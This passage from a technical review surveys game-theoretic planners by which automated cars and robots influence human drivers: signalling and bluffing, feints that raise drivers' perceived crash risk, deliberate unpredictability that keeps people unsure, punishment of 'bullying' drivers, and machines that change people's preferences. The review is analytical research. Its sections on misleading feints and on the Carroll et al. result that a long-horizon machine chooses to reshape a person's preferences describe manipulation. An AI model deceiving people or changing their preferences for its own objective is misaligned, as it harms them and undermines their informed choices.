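1. The second player does nothing. The first player's best response is an ordinary controller with a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the state by combining a prediction with each new measurement.
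2. The second player responds to that controller. It now has to estimate both the state and the first player's estimate of the state.
3. The first player responds in turn, and has to track the second player's estimates as well as the state.

If the state has four numbers, the players must track 4 numbers, then 8, then 12, and so on without limit. But in numerical experiments, the value of the game settled after a few rounds. Guan and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is for players to observe or affect each other's higher-order beliefs. At least in the games they tried, a solver can therefore stop early and still get nearly the right value.

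### Why estimation and control no longer separate

With only one controller, engineers can split an LQ problem with Gaussian noise into two parts. They design the filter without considering the costs, then design the controller as if the filter's estimate were exact. This works because the filter can account for the effect of the controller's known actions on the state, so the estimation error doesn't depend on those actions.

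A second player with private information breaks this separation. Let $z_t^M$ be the machine's estimate of the state and $e_t^M = x_t - z_t^M$ its error, and define $z_t^P$ and $e_t^P$ in the same way for the person. Each player acts on its own estimate, so that $u_t^i = -K^i z_t^i$. The machine can't see the person's estimate, so it predicts the person's action from its own. Before the next measurement, its error is

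$$e_{t+1}^M = (A - B^P K^P)\, e_t^M + B^P K^P e_t^P + w_t.$$

The person's gain $K^P$ now appears in the machine's error. If a driver steers hard because they are mistaken about where the lane is, the car moves in a way the machine doesn't expect. The machine's best filter depends on the person's policy, and both players' best policies depend on the filters. Each player also has a reason to signal, which means choosing actions partly for their effect on the other's estimate.

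Guan, Shames and Summers (2026), in *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information*, make the same type of game solvable with four restrictions:

- Each player uses a linear filter that stores only one estimate of the state.
- Each player's action is a linear function of that estimate.
- Both players know the whole model, including each other's costs and the accuracy of each other's sensors.
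- Each player assumes that the other's estimate equals its own.

The algorithm starts with a guess at both players' gains. A forward pass through time computes the best filters for those gains, and a backward pass computes the best gains for those filters, much as in the coupled Riccati recursion. The algorithm repeats the two passes until the results stop changing. The researchers show convergence only in numerical examples and have no proof that the algorithm always converges.

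The last restriction ends the regress, since a player who assumes the other's estimate equals its own has nothing further to work out. It also removes much of what makes private information interesting. If the machine's sensors pick up a cyclist in the fog, the machine will plan as though the driver has seen the cyclist too. It can still account for how an unexpected action would distort the driver's estimate. But it never treats the driver's current estimate as wrong in a particular direction, so it can't plan to correct a mistake or exploit it.

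Guan and colleagues compared this shortcut with strategies that allow any number of belief levels. In a simulated pursuit where both players had equally noisy sensors, the game's value differed by about 1% between the two approaches. When one player's sensor was almost perfect and the other's was nearly useless, it differed by 4% or 8%, depending on which player had the good sensor. In such cases, the strategies could be very different even though the values were close. Getting the strategy wrong is a more serious error than a small difference in value for someone who wants to predict how a machine will influence a person.

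The simulations also show how much good information can matter. When the pursuer was 30% less able to accelerate sideways, its cost rose by about a third. When its sideways position measurements had 50 times the variance, the cost rose to 2.6 times the original. Making this pursuer 50% better at accelerating sideways lowered the cost only to 1.9 times the original.

These games are zero-sum, so neither player ever wants to be understood by the other. Drivers at a merge, however, share an interest in avoiding a crash, and many of their signals are meant to help each other. Guan and colleagues list games that are not zero-sum as future work.

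### Removing signalling or keeping it

Some researchers avoid the difficulty by choosing who knows what so that actions reveal nothing extra. Suppose every car broadcast its private information one step after acting. Other drivers wouldn't need to interpret the nudge, because they would soon learn more from the broadcast than they could from the nudge. The players' beliefs based on shared information then don't depend on anyone's policy, and a backward calculation similar to the one for ordinary dynamic games can find an equilibrium. That equilibrium contains no signalling, so it can't include a nudge that works by changing the driver's mind.

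Vasal and Anastasopoulos (2016), in *Signaling equilibria for dynamic LQG games with asymmetric information*, keep signalling in the game. Each player has a private "type" that changes over time and that it knows exactly, and all players see all the actions. Vasal and Anastasopoulos look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each policy is the best one given the players' beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the policies by Bayes' rule. Policies and beliefs therefore depend on each other, as in the nudging example, where the meaning of a nudge depended on how often courteous cars nudged. Under certain conditions, there is an equilibrium in which actions are linear in the types and beliefs stay Gaussian.

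The simplest version shows what linear policies do to a bluff. Let the machine's type be a single number $x^M$, such as how urgently the car needs to merge, and let it edge over by

$$u^M = L x^M + m.$$

A driver who knows $L$ and $m$ can recover the urgency exactly, as $(u^M - m)/L$. If a designer doubles $L$ to make the car look more urgent, drivers divide by the doubled $L$ and infer the same urgency as before. The car can hide its urgency completely only by setting $L$ to zero, and then its movement no longer depends on urgency. It can hide its urgency partly when its type has more numbers than its action. For example, if the size of the nudge depends on both urgency and the state of the brakes, the driver learns only a mixture of the two. In Vasal and Anastasopoulos's numerical example, each player has two private numbers and a single action.

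The method is demanding because the solver needs an answer for every level of uncertainty the players might reach. It also lacks a general proof that an equilibrium exists.

Many of the assumptions that make these games solvable remove deception or limit how players can reason about it. Players who broadcast their private information have nothing left to signal, and a player who assumes the other shares its estimate can't recognise that the other has a false belief. Most of game theory relies on common knowledge of the model, but in an equilibrium this means that players also know each other's policies, which rules out the last row of the nudging table. Such a game can't include a driver who hasn't heard about the manufacturer's change, although real drivers often haven't.

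Guan and colleagues' work on best responses does include one direct form of interference. In their spacecraft example, each side can use a jammer to corrupt the other's sensor readings, but both know exactly how strong the jammers are. Guan and colleagues suggest that a player who doesn't know the jammers' strength could assign probabilities to several possible strengths. The player would then need a separate hierarchy of beliefs for each one, a problem they leave to later work.

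### Planning in belief space

*Stochastic Dynamic Games in Belief Space* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) extends the iterative LQ method by making the players' beliefs part of the state. Each belief is a Gaussian distribution, with a best estimate and a measure of uncertainty. The planner can then choose actions because they bring information or cause uncertainty. A racing car might head for a stretch of track where it can measure its position well, or press a rival to take a corner too fast or drive into a dark area.

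In the 2019 results, cars with this planner won 44% more races than cars without game theory and 34% more than cars without belief-space planning. All the cars were simulated and driven by software, so these figures don't show how well the method would predict or influence human drivers.

Schwarting and colleagues avoid the regress by assuming that any car's belief about a rival is the same as the rival's belief about itself. A car can therefore plan to make a rival uncertain, but not to give the rival a false idea of where the car is. The assumption wasn't strictly true in the races, because each car kept its own estimates, but the method still helped.

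Krusniak and colleagues criticise this kind of planner for limiting how players can compete over information, and they avoid beliefs about beliefs in another way. In their planner, a policy is a rule that turns a player's recent observations into an action, so a player only needs to know which observations an opponent might have had to predict that opponent. The planner therefore keeps a large sample of possible situations, along with what each player would have observed in them. All players can in principle compute the same sample, since they know the rules and the starting probabilities.

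A player therefore has to largely ignore its own observations when it updates the sample. If it applied them to the whole sample, it would be planning against opponents who don't match the real ones. The experiments applied the player's real observations to 10% of the sample, because the sample could drift away from reality if the player ignored them completely. The player still uses all its recent observations when it chooses an action.

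Krusniak and colleagues tested the planner in simulated games of tag between two drones that could see only in the direction they were flying. The full planner accounted for what a drone might see later, so the drone could turn briefly to check where its opponent was. A passive drone used past observations but didn't plan for future ones. The table shows the pursuer's average cost over 20 trials, which is higher when the drones are further apart.

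| | Passive pursuer | Active pursuer |
|---|---|---|
| Passive evader | 12.58 | 9.97 |
| Active evader | 13.97 | 12.98 |

Planning to gather information helped a player against every kind of opponent it faced. The same was true in nearly all the other games. In one, set in a warehouse, a robot first drove to a station that reported another robot's position, then chose the task farther from that robot. The exception was a version of tag with obstacles, where the evader did worse when it planned this way. Krusniak and colleagues suspect that good hiding requires a longer memory than the planner had.

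The planner is still too slow for a real drone. In tag, each improvement step took about 0.085 seconds per player, and the experiments used 100 steps per plan, so each plan took more than eight seconds per player. The players can also settle on different equilibria, as two cars at a merge can. In one run, the pursuer expected the evader to turn right at the boundary while the evader planned to turn left, so the pursuer headed to the wrong place. Computing several candidate equilibria and keeping them all in the sample reduced the problem.

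The planner also uses only deterministic policies, which never choose between actions at random. Krusniak and colleagues expect that allowing random choices would matter in games about information. It would matter for the courteous car, whose bluff worked only when it sometimes nudged and sometimes held back in situations that looked identical.

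## Tests with human drivers, in one encounter and over many

The planners described so far were tested mostly on simulated drivers, who usually followed the decision rule the planner assumed. That rule may not fit real drivers even in the first encounter, or it may fit at first and then fail as they get used to the car.

### A driver model on real motorways

*A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) tests the driver model behind the influence-aware planner of Sadigh and colleagues. The model's cost function has terms for keeping a preferred speed, staying near the centre of a lane, staying on the road and avoiding other cars. The researchers rebuilt the model and fitted it to drone recordings of German motorways, using 5,581 cases in which a driver moved one lane to the left. They left out moves to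 the right because German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the cost function has no term for that rule.

The researchers fitted separate weights to each lane change, then had the fitted model drive in the same scene. They also gave the model the exact future path of every neighbouring car, so this was an easier test than predicting a driver on the road. The fitting failed for 2,302 of the lane changes. In the other 3,279, the model often did something the real driver had not done.

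| What the model did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Changed lanes, as the real driver had | 40.2% |
| Hit another vehicle | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the vehicle in front | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

Siebinga and colleagues distinguish tactical behaviour (which manoeuvre a driver makes) from operational behaviour (how the driver carries it out). Average distance error can hide a tactical mistake. If the modelled car drifts sideways into a neighbouring car, it may be only a metre or two from the real driver's position, so the error looks small even though the model has predicted a crash. The researchers therefore checked the manoeuvre first and compared the details afterwards.

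The model also got the details of lane changes wrong. When it did change lanes, it left an average gap of 0.85 seconds to the vehicle in front, compared with 1.05 seconds for the real drivers. Relative to the size of the gap, it closed in about two and a half times as fast as they did.

Many of the crashes came from how the model represents closeness. It penalizes entering a zone of fixed size around every other car. A driver who squeezes into a busy left lane enters that zone, and the fitting can match this behavior only by giving collisions a low weight, as if the driver hardly minded being near other cars. With that weight, the fitted model stays in its own lane and runs into the vehicle ahead. The model also planned only five video frames ahead, or a fifth of a second, which is too short for joining a slow left lane to overtake a truck further on to show any benefit.

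A controller may drive safely even with a poor driver model. Siebinga and colleagues accept that a model can be "good enough" if the controller copes with the largest errors the model is likely to make, but they argue that engineers have to show this separately for each controller. Their study did not include a controller, so we can't infer from it how often a car using this model would drive badly. Some errors would make the car reckless, for example if it sped up because the model wrongly predicted that a neighbouring driver would stay in lane. Other errors would make the car timid, because the model would predict that people will drive closer to it than they do.

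Models of the same general kind can do better. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) models a driver who compares about 30 possible paths over the next five seconds and is more likely to pick the better ones. Risk depends on the time gap to other cars, and collisions carry a heavy penalty that the fitting can't reduce, which should prevent the kind of failure seen in Delft. On recordings from a US highway, the model predicted drivers in new scenes better than standard traffic rules did, and better still when each driver had their own weights. Accuracy also depended on predicting how other cars would slow down in response.

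The scoring was lenient, since it counted the closest of the model's three most likely paths. Even so, the Delft result seems to be stronger evidence against one set of cost terms and a very short horizon than against the idea that drivers minimise a cost. Both studies also used recordings of people driving among other people, so they don't show how drivers respond to an automated car.

### Encounters with automated cars

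Sadigh and colleagues first tested their planner with eight people, who drove in a simulator that showed the road from above. Their analysis relied mostly on averaged paths and whether people yielded. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) had people merge with a car run by that planner and compared this with pairs of people merging. They measured merging success, perceived safety, workload and participants' impressions of the other vehicle. These measures revealed important differences in drivers' experience that a check for collisions would miss.

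Scarì and colleagues also reviewed earlier tests and found most of them rudimentary. In one of the most thorough tests, 24 participants met the controller only three times each. Newer experiments are larger and control the encounter more closely. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) analyses 50 New York drivers who met three styles of automated car at a simulated intersection. The car matched the participant's speed as they approached, so that both arrived at about the same time and one had to yield.

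*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recordings made by Waymo's self-driving cars on public roads to compare 706 cases of a driver cutting in front of the Waymo car with 3,172 cases of a driver cutting in front of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of human drivers. The difference remained among cases in which the car behind was going 40 to 65 km/h. But gaps under five metres were rarer in front of the Waymo car (9.1% of cases) than in front of human drivers (14.4%).

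Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may be exploiting a car they know won't contest the gap, or they may have learned, correctly, that the car brakes reliably, which makes a shorter gap less risky. The researchers cite the higher relative speed of drivers who cut in front of the Waymo car as support for exploitation. But a driver who cuts in at a higher speed than the car behind is pulling away from it, and can safely leave a shorter gap. The median speed advantage was 6.9 km/h in front of the Waymo car and 3.8 km/h in front of human drivers, and the speed-matched comparison did not adjust for this. Some of the difference in gaps may therefore be unrelated to what drivers think of self-driving cars.

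If the rest is real, it is influence that no planner chose. The Waymo car did nothing special at the moment of the cut-in, and drivers were responding to its usual behaviour, which they knew from experience or by reputation. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) summarises other field studies in which people merged abruptly in front of automated cars and aggressive drivers were the most likely to take advantage. Researchers have to follow the same people over many encounters to see how such habits form.

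### Influence that fades

Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, did this with the standard leader-follower planner. Each participant met the automated car 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Forty-five people took part online, where they watched the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. Ten others drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. They first practised without the automated car until they reached expert scores, so that later changes would not simply reflect better driving.

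At first, the car often got people to yield. By the last encounter, the online participants passed it significantly more often than in the first, and the in-person drivers got significantly further along the road. The online roundabout was an exception, because people rarely yielded there even at the start, perhaps thinking they had right of way.

Sagheb and colleagues conclude that people learn to anticipate the car and work around it, for instance by changing lanes before it merges. Anticipation alone can't fully explain this, because the planner's model already assumes that the driver knows the car's plan. The model leaves out what the driver learns about the car's policy. A driver who has noticed that the car avoids crashes can commit to passing and leave the car to react, which makes the driver the leader. The planner still treats the driver as a follower and each encounter as a new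 game, so it predicts that the car's influence will last longer than it does.

The size of the effect may depend on the car's objective. The car in this study was meant to slow participants down, and they earned points for making progress, so they had a strong reason to look for a way around it. A car meant only to merge might have kept its influence for longer.

### Keeping people uncertain

The proposed remedy was to make the car harder to predict. Sagheb and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. The simplest adds random noise to the car's actions, within limits meant to prevent crashes. Another rewards the car for following a path unlike its earlier ones. The third rewards it for keeping the person unsure about its goals, such as whether it cares about avoiding a collision. If $b$ is the person's belief about those goals at the next encounter, the car minimises

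$$J^M - \lambda H(b),$$

where $H(b)$ is the entropy of the belief, a measure of uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets how much the car values it. If the person thinks it equally likely that the car does or doesn't care about collisions, the entropy is 1 bit. If the person is 90% sure either way, it is only 0.47 bits.

With the numbers in the merging example from the start, the driver should yield whenever the chance that the car won't back off is above 10%. A car that usually backs off can therefore get drivers to yield every time, as long as it holds its course often enough to make them worry about a crash.

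In simulations, the car that kept drivers unsure about its goals slowed all five types of simulated driver more than the standard planner or the noisy version did. In a later test of this approach, 11 people walked back and forth across a room, collecting blocks to build a tower, while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. Each person met the standard drone 25 times and the unpredictable one 25 times. The standard drone always backed up when the person came within a fixed distance, while the unpredictable drone switched at random between a larger and a smaller distance.

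The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing up, which the researchers took as a sign that people yielded more. But that time also depends on how close the drone lets people come before it reacts, so it doesn't measure only what people did. The experiment gives only weak evidence that influence fades. The standard drone backed up more in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

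### Punishing drivers who push in

An earlier experiment discouraged drivers from taking advantage of an automated car by giving the car a rule that drivers could easily learn. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, had people play an online game in which their car and an automated car approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that starts closer has right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took to cross. They could "bully" the automated car, mainly by driving onto the bridge out of turn and forcing it to reverse.

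In the control group, the car always backed off. In the other group, it followed the right-of-way rules until someone bullied it, then punished that person in the next round. To design the punishment, the researchers looked for the policy that was best for the car among those that would cost the person at least a set amount $c$:

$$\min_{\pi^M} J^M\big(\pi^M, BR^P(\pi^M)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^P\big(\pi^M, BR^P(\pi^M)\big) \ge c.$$

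Without the constraint, this is an ordinary Stackelberg game, in which the car would always cross first. The harshest punishment would be to block the bridge forever, but that would also hurt the car. The researchers set $c$ so that a punished driver could earn at most 2 cents. The car drove onto the bridge and crept across until enough time had passed.

In the simplified game that the researchers solved, a driver earns 12 cents by crossing first and 10 cents by waiting for the car, so bullying gains 2 cents, but it costs at least 8 cents in the next round. Of the 31 people who bullied the punishing car at least once, 14 never did so again. All 16 people who bullied the control car did it more than once. One punished participant wrote that "it only took one time" to see that the gains were quickly lost.

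The car also honked while a driver was bullying it and throughout each punishing round. Cooper and colleagues report that without the horn, people didn't understand why the car behaved as it did. No group faced the punishment without the honking, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Among people who faced the punishing car, 85% called its driving fair, compared with 91% in the control group, a difference that was not significant. 73% of them called their own driving fair, compared with 32% in the control group.

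This car's threat, like the reaction rules in reverse Stackelberg games, influenced people only once they had learned to predict how the car would respond to their actions. On a real road, the same car may not meet the same driver again for weeks, and blocking a bridge would also punish everyone waiting behind. A fleet could apply the rule more consistently, but only if its cars could recognise individual drivers.

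### Modelling how the driver changes

In the 2025 framework, whose definition of influence appeared earlier, Sagheb and colleagues make the driver's adaptation part of the planning problem. They summarise the driver's history in two hidden variables. The variable $z_t$ is the driver's current strategy, such as driving defensively or aggressively. The variable $\phi_t$ describes the rules by which that strategy changes, such as "slow down after the car merges". The model is

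$$u_t^P = \pi^P(x_t, z_t),$$

$$z_{t+1} = g_s(x_t, u_t^M, u_t^P, z_t, \phi_t), \qquad \phi_{t+1} = g_l(x_t, u_t^M, u_t^P, \phi_t).$$

In the earlier example, a driver brakes for merging cars at first and later closes the gap. A model with a fixed $\phi$ keeps predicting that the driver will brake. With the second update, $g_l$, the planner can predict the change and may merge less often now to keep its influence later.

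The planner can't observe $z_t$ or $\phi_t$, so, as with the hidden goals in the previous section, it keeps a belief about both and may probe the driver to improve that belief.

Older methods are special cases. For the leader-follower planner, $z_t$ is the car's own upcoming plan, which the driver is assumed to know, and $\phi_t$ is empty, so nothing is hidden from the planner. Other methods learn how a person's strategy changes from one encounter to the next, but treat the rules behind that change as constant. They also plan as if the hidden variables would become known at the next step, so they never act just to learn about the person. Both approaches leave out $g_l$.

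The equations don't specify $g_l$, though. In one simulation, drivers switched between following and leading depending on how often the car had recently merged, and the planner represented $\phi$ as exactly that choice. Over 100 encounters, this planner slowed the drivers more than the leader-follower planner did and had fewer collisions. Real drivers may adapt in ways the planner doesn't model.

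The framework's first user study is the same 11-person drone experiment. The researchers now describe the unpredictable drone as a simplified version of the framework, in which $\phi$ is the person's belief about the drone's goals and the drone looks one belief update ahead. In the second study, which was new, 20 college-age participants drove in a simulator against the standard planner, a noisy version of it and the full framework. Each person met each controller 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, or 180 encounters in all.

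All three controllers influenced people at first. Over the whole study, participants made significantly less progress against the full framework than against either alternative. The full framework also had fewer collisions than both at the intersection, and about as many as the noisy planner on the highway. These results are good evidence that a planner can influence people for longer if it models how they adapt. But the objective was again to hold people back, and participants were scored only on making progress, staying on the road and avoiding crashes. Thirty back-to-back encounters are also very different from meeting the same car once a day for a month.

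Participants found the full framework harder to predict than the other two controllers, and said they had to change their own driving more. Even the noisy planner was easier to predict, so random variation in steering and speed doesn't seem to explain the confusion. The survey had no question about whether they trusted the car.

### The cost in trust

Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, asked that question. Their controller estimates the driver's belief $b$ that the car will give way, from 0 (certain that it won't) to 1 (certain that it will). One mode, meant to preserve influence, adds the cost

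$$0.8\,\big(1 - H(b)\big)^2 + 0.2\,b^2,$$

and the other, meant to build trust, adds

$$0.9\,H(b)^2 + 0.1\,(1-b)^2.$$

In both modes, the planner effectively rules out any plan whose predicted risk of a collision or failed merge is too high. The table shows what the two formulas reward.

| Driver's belief that the car will give way | Cost in influence mode | Cost in trust mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
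| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

Influence mode favours drivers who can't tell what the car will do, while trust mode favours drivers who can. Trust mode favours a driver who is sure the car will push in almost as strongly as one who is sure it will yield, so "trust" in the formula mostly means that the driver can predict the car.

A third version can switch modes between encounters. It uses influence mode if fewer than 60% of its last five merges succeeded, or if the driver seems to expect it to yield. Otherwise it uses trust mode.

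Thirty people tried all three versions in a simulator, merging 20 times against each. Drivers made the most progress against the version that always used trust mode, and their progress grew over time as they learned to exploit it. They made significantly less progress against the switching version. Mun and colleagues call the switching version as effective as the one that always used influence mode, but they only failed to find a difference between the two, which doesn't establish that they are equal.

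Participants also rated each version from 1 to 7. The table gives the medians.

| | Always trust mode | Switching | Always influence mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the car to behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Felt comfortable | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Felt tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The switching version earned significantly more trust than the one that always used influence mode, but its median trust rating was still below the middle of the scale, and it made people just as uneasy. Its main advantage may be practical, because it takes only about 0.11 seconds per decision. That was fast enough for the researchers to run it on a small electric vehicle, which merged in front of a human driver in ten repeated encounters.

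People trusted the car less when it kept its influence by being unpredictable, but the ratings don't show why. The most trusted version was both easier to predict and more willing to give way, so people may have disliked not knowing what the other versions would do, or being made to yield. To separate these explanations, a study would need to test a car that is assertive but predictable.

Mun and colleagues tried such a car only in simulation, where it influenced drivers no more than the trust-mode car did. They concluded that influence depends on how predictable the car is, not on which way the driver's belief about it leans. But this conclusion follows from how they programmed the simulated drivers, who became cautious when they were unsure about the car and aggressive when they stayed sure about it, whichever way they were sure. A real driver who is certain that a car won't back off has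 a good reason to yield, as the merging example suggests. Cooper and colleagues' punishing car was also predictable, yet it discouraged bullying. Whether lasting influence requires unpredictability is therefore an open question.

It is also unclear whether the controller estimated drivers' beliefs correctly. The researchers couldn't observe those beliefs, so they compared the controller's estimates with ones they calculated afterwards from the recorded driving. The two sets matched closely, but both relied on the same assumptions about how belief shapes strategy, so the match mostly shows that the methods are consistent with each other. If a driver had begun to block the car out of annoyance, both methods could have counted this as a stronger belief that the car would give way.

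## Changes in belief and preference that behaviour alone cannot separate

A driver who is annoyed with a merging car and a driver who expects it to give way may block it in the same way. A game with a fixed human cost function allows only the second explanation, because it assumes that what the person wants doesn't change. Any new behaviour must then be a best response to new circumstances, such as a smaller gap or a new belief about the car. If the person's preferences have changed, the modeller will mistake that for a change in circumstances.

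### Two reasons to yield

Suppose a driver yields to a merging car when the expected loss from a crash is greater than the loss from the delay. The driver would lose 100 in a crash and 5 from the delay. The driver thinks the probability of a crash is 0.02, so the expected loss from going is 2, which is less than 5, and the driver goes.

Now the car feints towards the lane line a few times. The feints don't make a crash any more likely, but they raise the driver's estimate of its probability from 0.02 to 0.08. The expected loss from a crash rises from 2 to 8, so the driver yields. A second driver sees no feints and still puts the probability at 0.02, but now minds the wait less, so the loss from the delay is only 1. That is less than the expected crash loss of 2, so this driver yields too.

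The car gets its gap both times. The feints have misled the first driver, who loses 5 by waiting but would have lost 2 by going. The second driver loses 1 by waiting instead of 2 by going, which is a good choice given what this driver now wants.

Let $p$ be the crash probability a driver believes, $L$ the crash loss and $D$ the delay cost. If the driver yields, we learn only that $pL > D$. Watching the same encounter many times doesn't help much, because under the quantal response rule, how often a driver yields depends on the difference $pL - D$. If $L = 100$, a driver with $p = 0.06$ and $D = 5$ would yield as often as one with $p = 0.02$ and $D = 1$, since the difference is 1 for both.

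A modeller who has fixed $L$ at 100 and $D$ at 5 must conclude that the second driver expects a crash with a probability above 0.05. If the model also assumes that drivers know the true probability, the modeller must conclude that the car really has become more dangerous. The first driver then appears to be responding sensibly to a threat, and the game has no term to represent anyone being misled.

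It has no term for losing a say in the outcome either. If the car blocks the lane and the second driver has to wait, the delay costs 1, the same as when the driver chose to yield. The comparison of costs in the cursor experiments also left out this loss.

### What driving data leave open

Mun and colleagues ran into this problem with their belief-aware controller. In their model, a driver's belief about the car affects the driver's actions only by changing the weights the driver puts on progress and safety. They write that fitting the recorded actions is "insufficient to uniquely recover the latent hierarchy", meaning the belief and the weights that depend on it. So they added terms that pull the weights towards those they expected for each belief, and the belief towards an estimate based on the cars' movements. This produces a single answer, but one that depends heavily on these assumptions.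 Sagheb and colleagues note that in related models the hidden variable may stand for a person's strategy, preferences or willingness to adapt. A planner can predict the next action without determining which of these has changed.

Economists call this the identification problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys attempts to infer what people want and believe from their choices over time. In a problem with two states and two actions, the frequencies of a person's choices give only two numbers, but there are nine unknowns: four rewards, four beliefs about where each action leads, and a discount factor.

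Even an engineer who knows the driver's beliefs can't recover a unique cost. Take any function $h$ of the state and replace the driver's cost $g$ with

$$\tilde g(x,u) = g(x,u) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(x') \mid x,u] - h(x),$$

where $x'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The amount added at each step cancels against the amount subtracted at the next. Over a long drive, the expected total changes by $-h(x_1)$ whatever the driver does, so both costs predict the same driving. Rawat and Rust point out that this agreement can end when the environment changes, because the expectation in the formula comes from the old environment and the terms no longer cancel. For the driver, the merging car is part of the environment. A cost that fits today's traffic perfectly may therefore fail to predict how people will react to a car with a new policy.

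Linear-quadratic problems leave less ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, with a single state variable, one agent's policy leaves two numbers in the quadratic reward undetermined, besides a constant. The policy of a second agent with the same reward can determine both numbers if it is different enough from the first.

Payoffs are harder to identify in a game with another player. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) shows that observed choices reveal only averages over what the other player might do. If a game has two states and each player has two actions, a researcher who puts no restrictions on the payoffs needs to see the person face at least three different policies from the other player, and at least two different laws for how actions change the state, to identify those payoffs.

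Meeting these minimums may still not be enough in practice. Three policies in which the other player acts with probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 would count as different, but a researcher could learn almost nothing about the payoffs from the data. In the simplest case, a researcher with a tenth as much variation between policies needs about a hundred times as much data. Liu and Lin illustrate this with American Airlines' decisions about which routes to fly. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the cases where both airlines appeared, so its behaviour varied little. Even the best-measured effect of Southwest on American's payoffs had an uncertainty interval about six times as wide as the range of observed behaviour. A fleet of cars that all run the same software would cause a similar problem.

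Liu and Lin also assume that payoffs stay the same when the other player's policy changes. This may be reasonable for airlines, but it is a serious limitation for studying influence. To learn what drivers want, researchers would need to expose them to different machine policies, and those policies may change what drivers want.

These methods also rely on an assumption about how well people plan. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that without such an assumption, we can't infer people's preferences from their behaviour, and observing them in more tasks may not help. In principle, a driver who keeps yielding could be a good planner who wants to yield or a very bad planner who wants to avoid yielding.

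### Observations that could tell the drivers apart

Researchers can do better by collecting more than driving data. In the yielding example, several observations would separate the two drivers:

| Observation | Driver misled by feints | Driver who minds delay less |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability of a crash | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Would pay 3 to avoid the same delay on an empty road | Yes | No |
| Meets an ordinary car after the machine has gone | Goes | Yields |
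| Learns that the true probability is 0.02 | Goes | Yields |

The offer to pay 3 works because it involves no risk of a crash, so only the delay cost matters. The test without the machine works only if the first driver fears that machine in particular. If the feints have made the driver wary of all merging cars, both drivers will keep yielding. Correcting the belief directly is a better test if the driver trusts the correction.

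Stated beliefs have their own problems, since drivers may not think in probabilities. Stated preferences can also depend on how researchers ask about them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites experiments in which more people favoured a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the equivalent death rate.

Ratings can also mislead when a person can't tell outcomes apart. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives an example with three possible outcomes, one that the person recognises and two that they can't distinguish. Whatever the person really wants, some reward function that fits their feedback ranks one of the indistinguishable outcomes highest, even if it is the worst of the three. Modelling the person's beliefs doesn't always remove this ambiguity. If a driver couldn't tell a harmless feint from a near miss, their ratings would be ambiguous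 in the same way.

Sometimes researchers can treat one of the two unknowns as known. Rawat and Rust describe a study that recovered professional tennis players' beliefs about how each serve would affect their chance of winning. This was possible because the researchers could safely assume that the players wanted to win, whereas drivers don't have such a clear goal.

Another approach uses a variable that changes what people expect the other player to do without changing their own payoffs. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), such a variable can separate beliefs from payoffs if researchers also have good estimates of the beliefs at two of its values. One study found significant evidence that Burger King held biased beliefs, and that assuming its beliefs were correct made the effects of competition look much weaker than they were. A "test vehicle" sign on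 the car might be such a variable if it changes what drivers expect the car to do but not how much they mind waiting.

### Models in which preferences change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make the person's goals part of the state, using a model called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. A variable $\theta_t$ determines how the person evaluates events at time $t$, and the machine's action $a_t$ can change it:

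$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the outside world, and each value of $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$.

This model can represent the second driver's growing patience, but on its own it doesn't separate the two drivers. Carroll and colleagues let $\theta$ cover anything that affects a person's evaluations, including beliefs and emotions, because current methods for learning rewards mix these together. Perceiving a higher risk of a crash would therefore change $\theta$, just as becoming more patient would. They think beliefs deserve separate treatment, but point out that a modeller who separates them still has to make a value judgement, for example that outcomes should be judged by what the person would think of them with correct beliefs. That judgement is easy to make when the belief is about the probability of a crash,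 because such a belief can be right or wrong.

Once preferences can change, a machine designed to satisfy them may do better by changing them. Suppose merging cars can make the driver more patient, so that the delay cost falls from 5 to 1. Over 20 encounters, the impatient driver always goes, at a total cost of 40, while the patient driver always yields, at a total of 20. A car that minimises the driver's cost, as the driver feels it at the time, should therefore make the driver patient if doing so costs less than 20. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a class of models with two possible sets of preferences. If life after the influence is better on average, by the person's new standards, than the best available life without it, a machine with a long enough horizon will always choose to influence the person.

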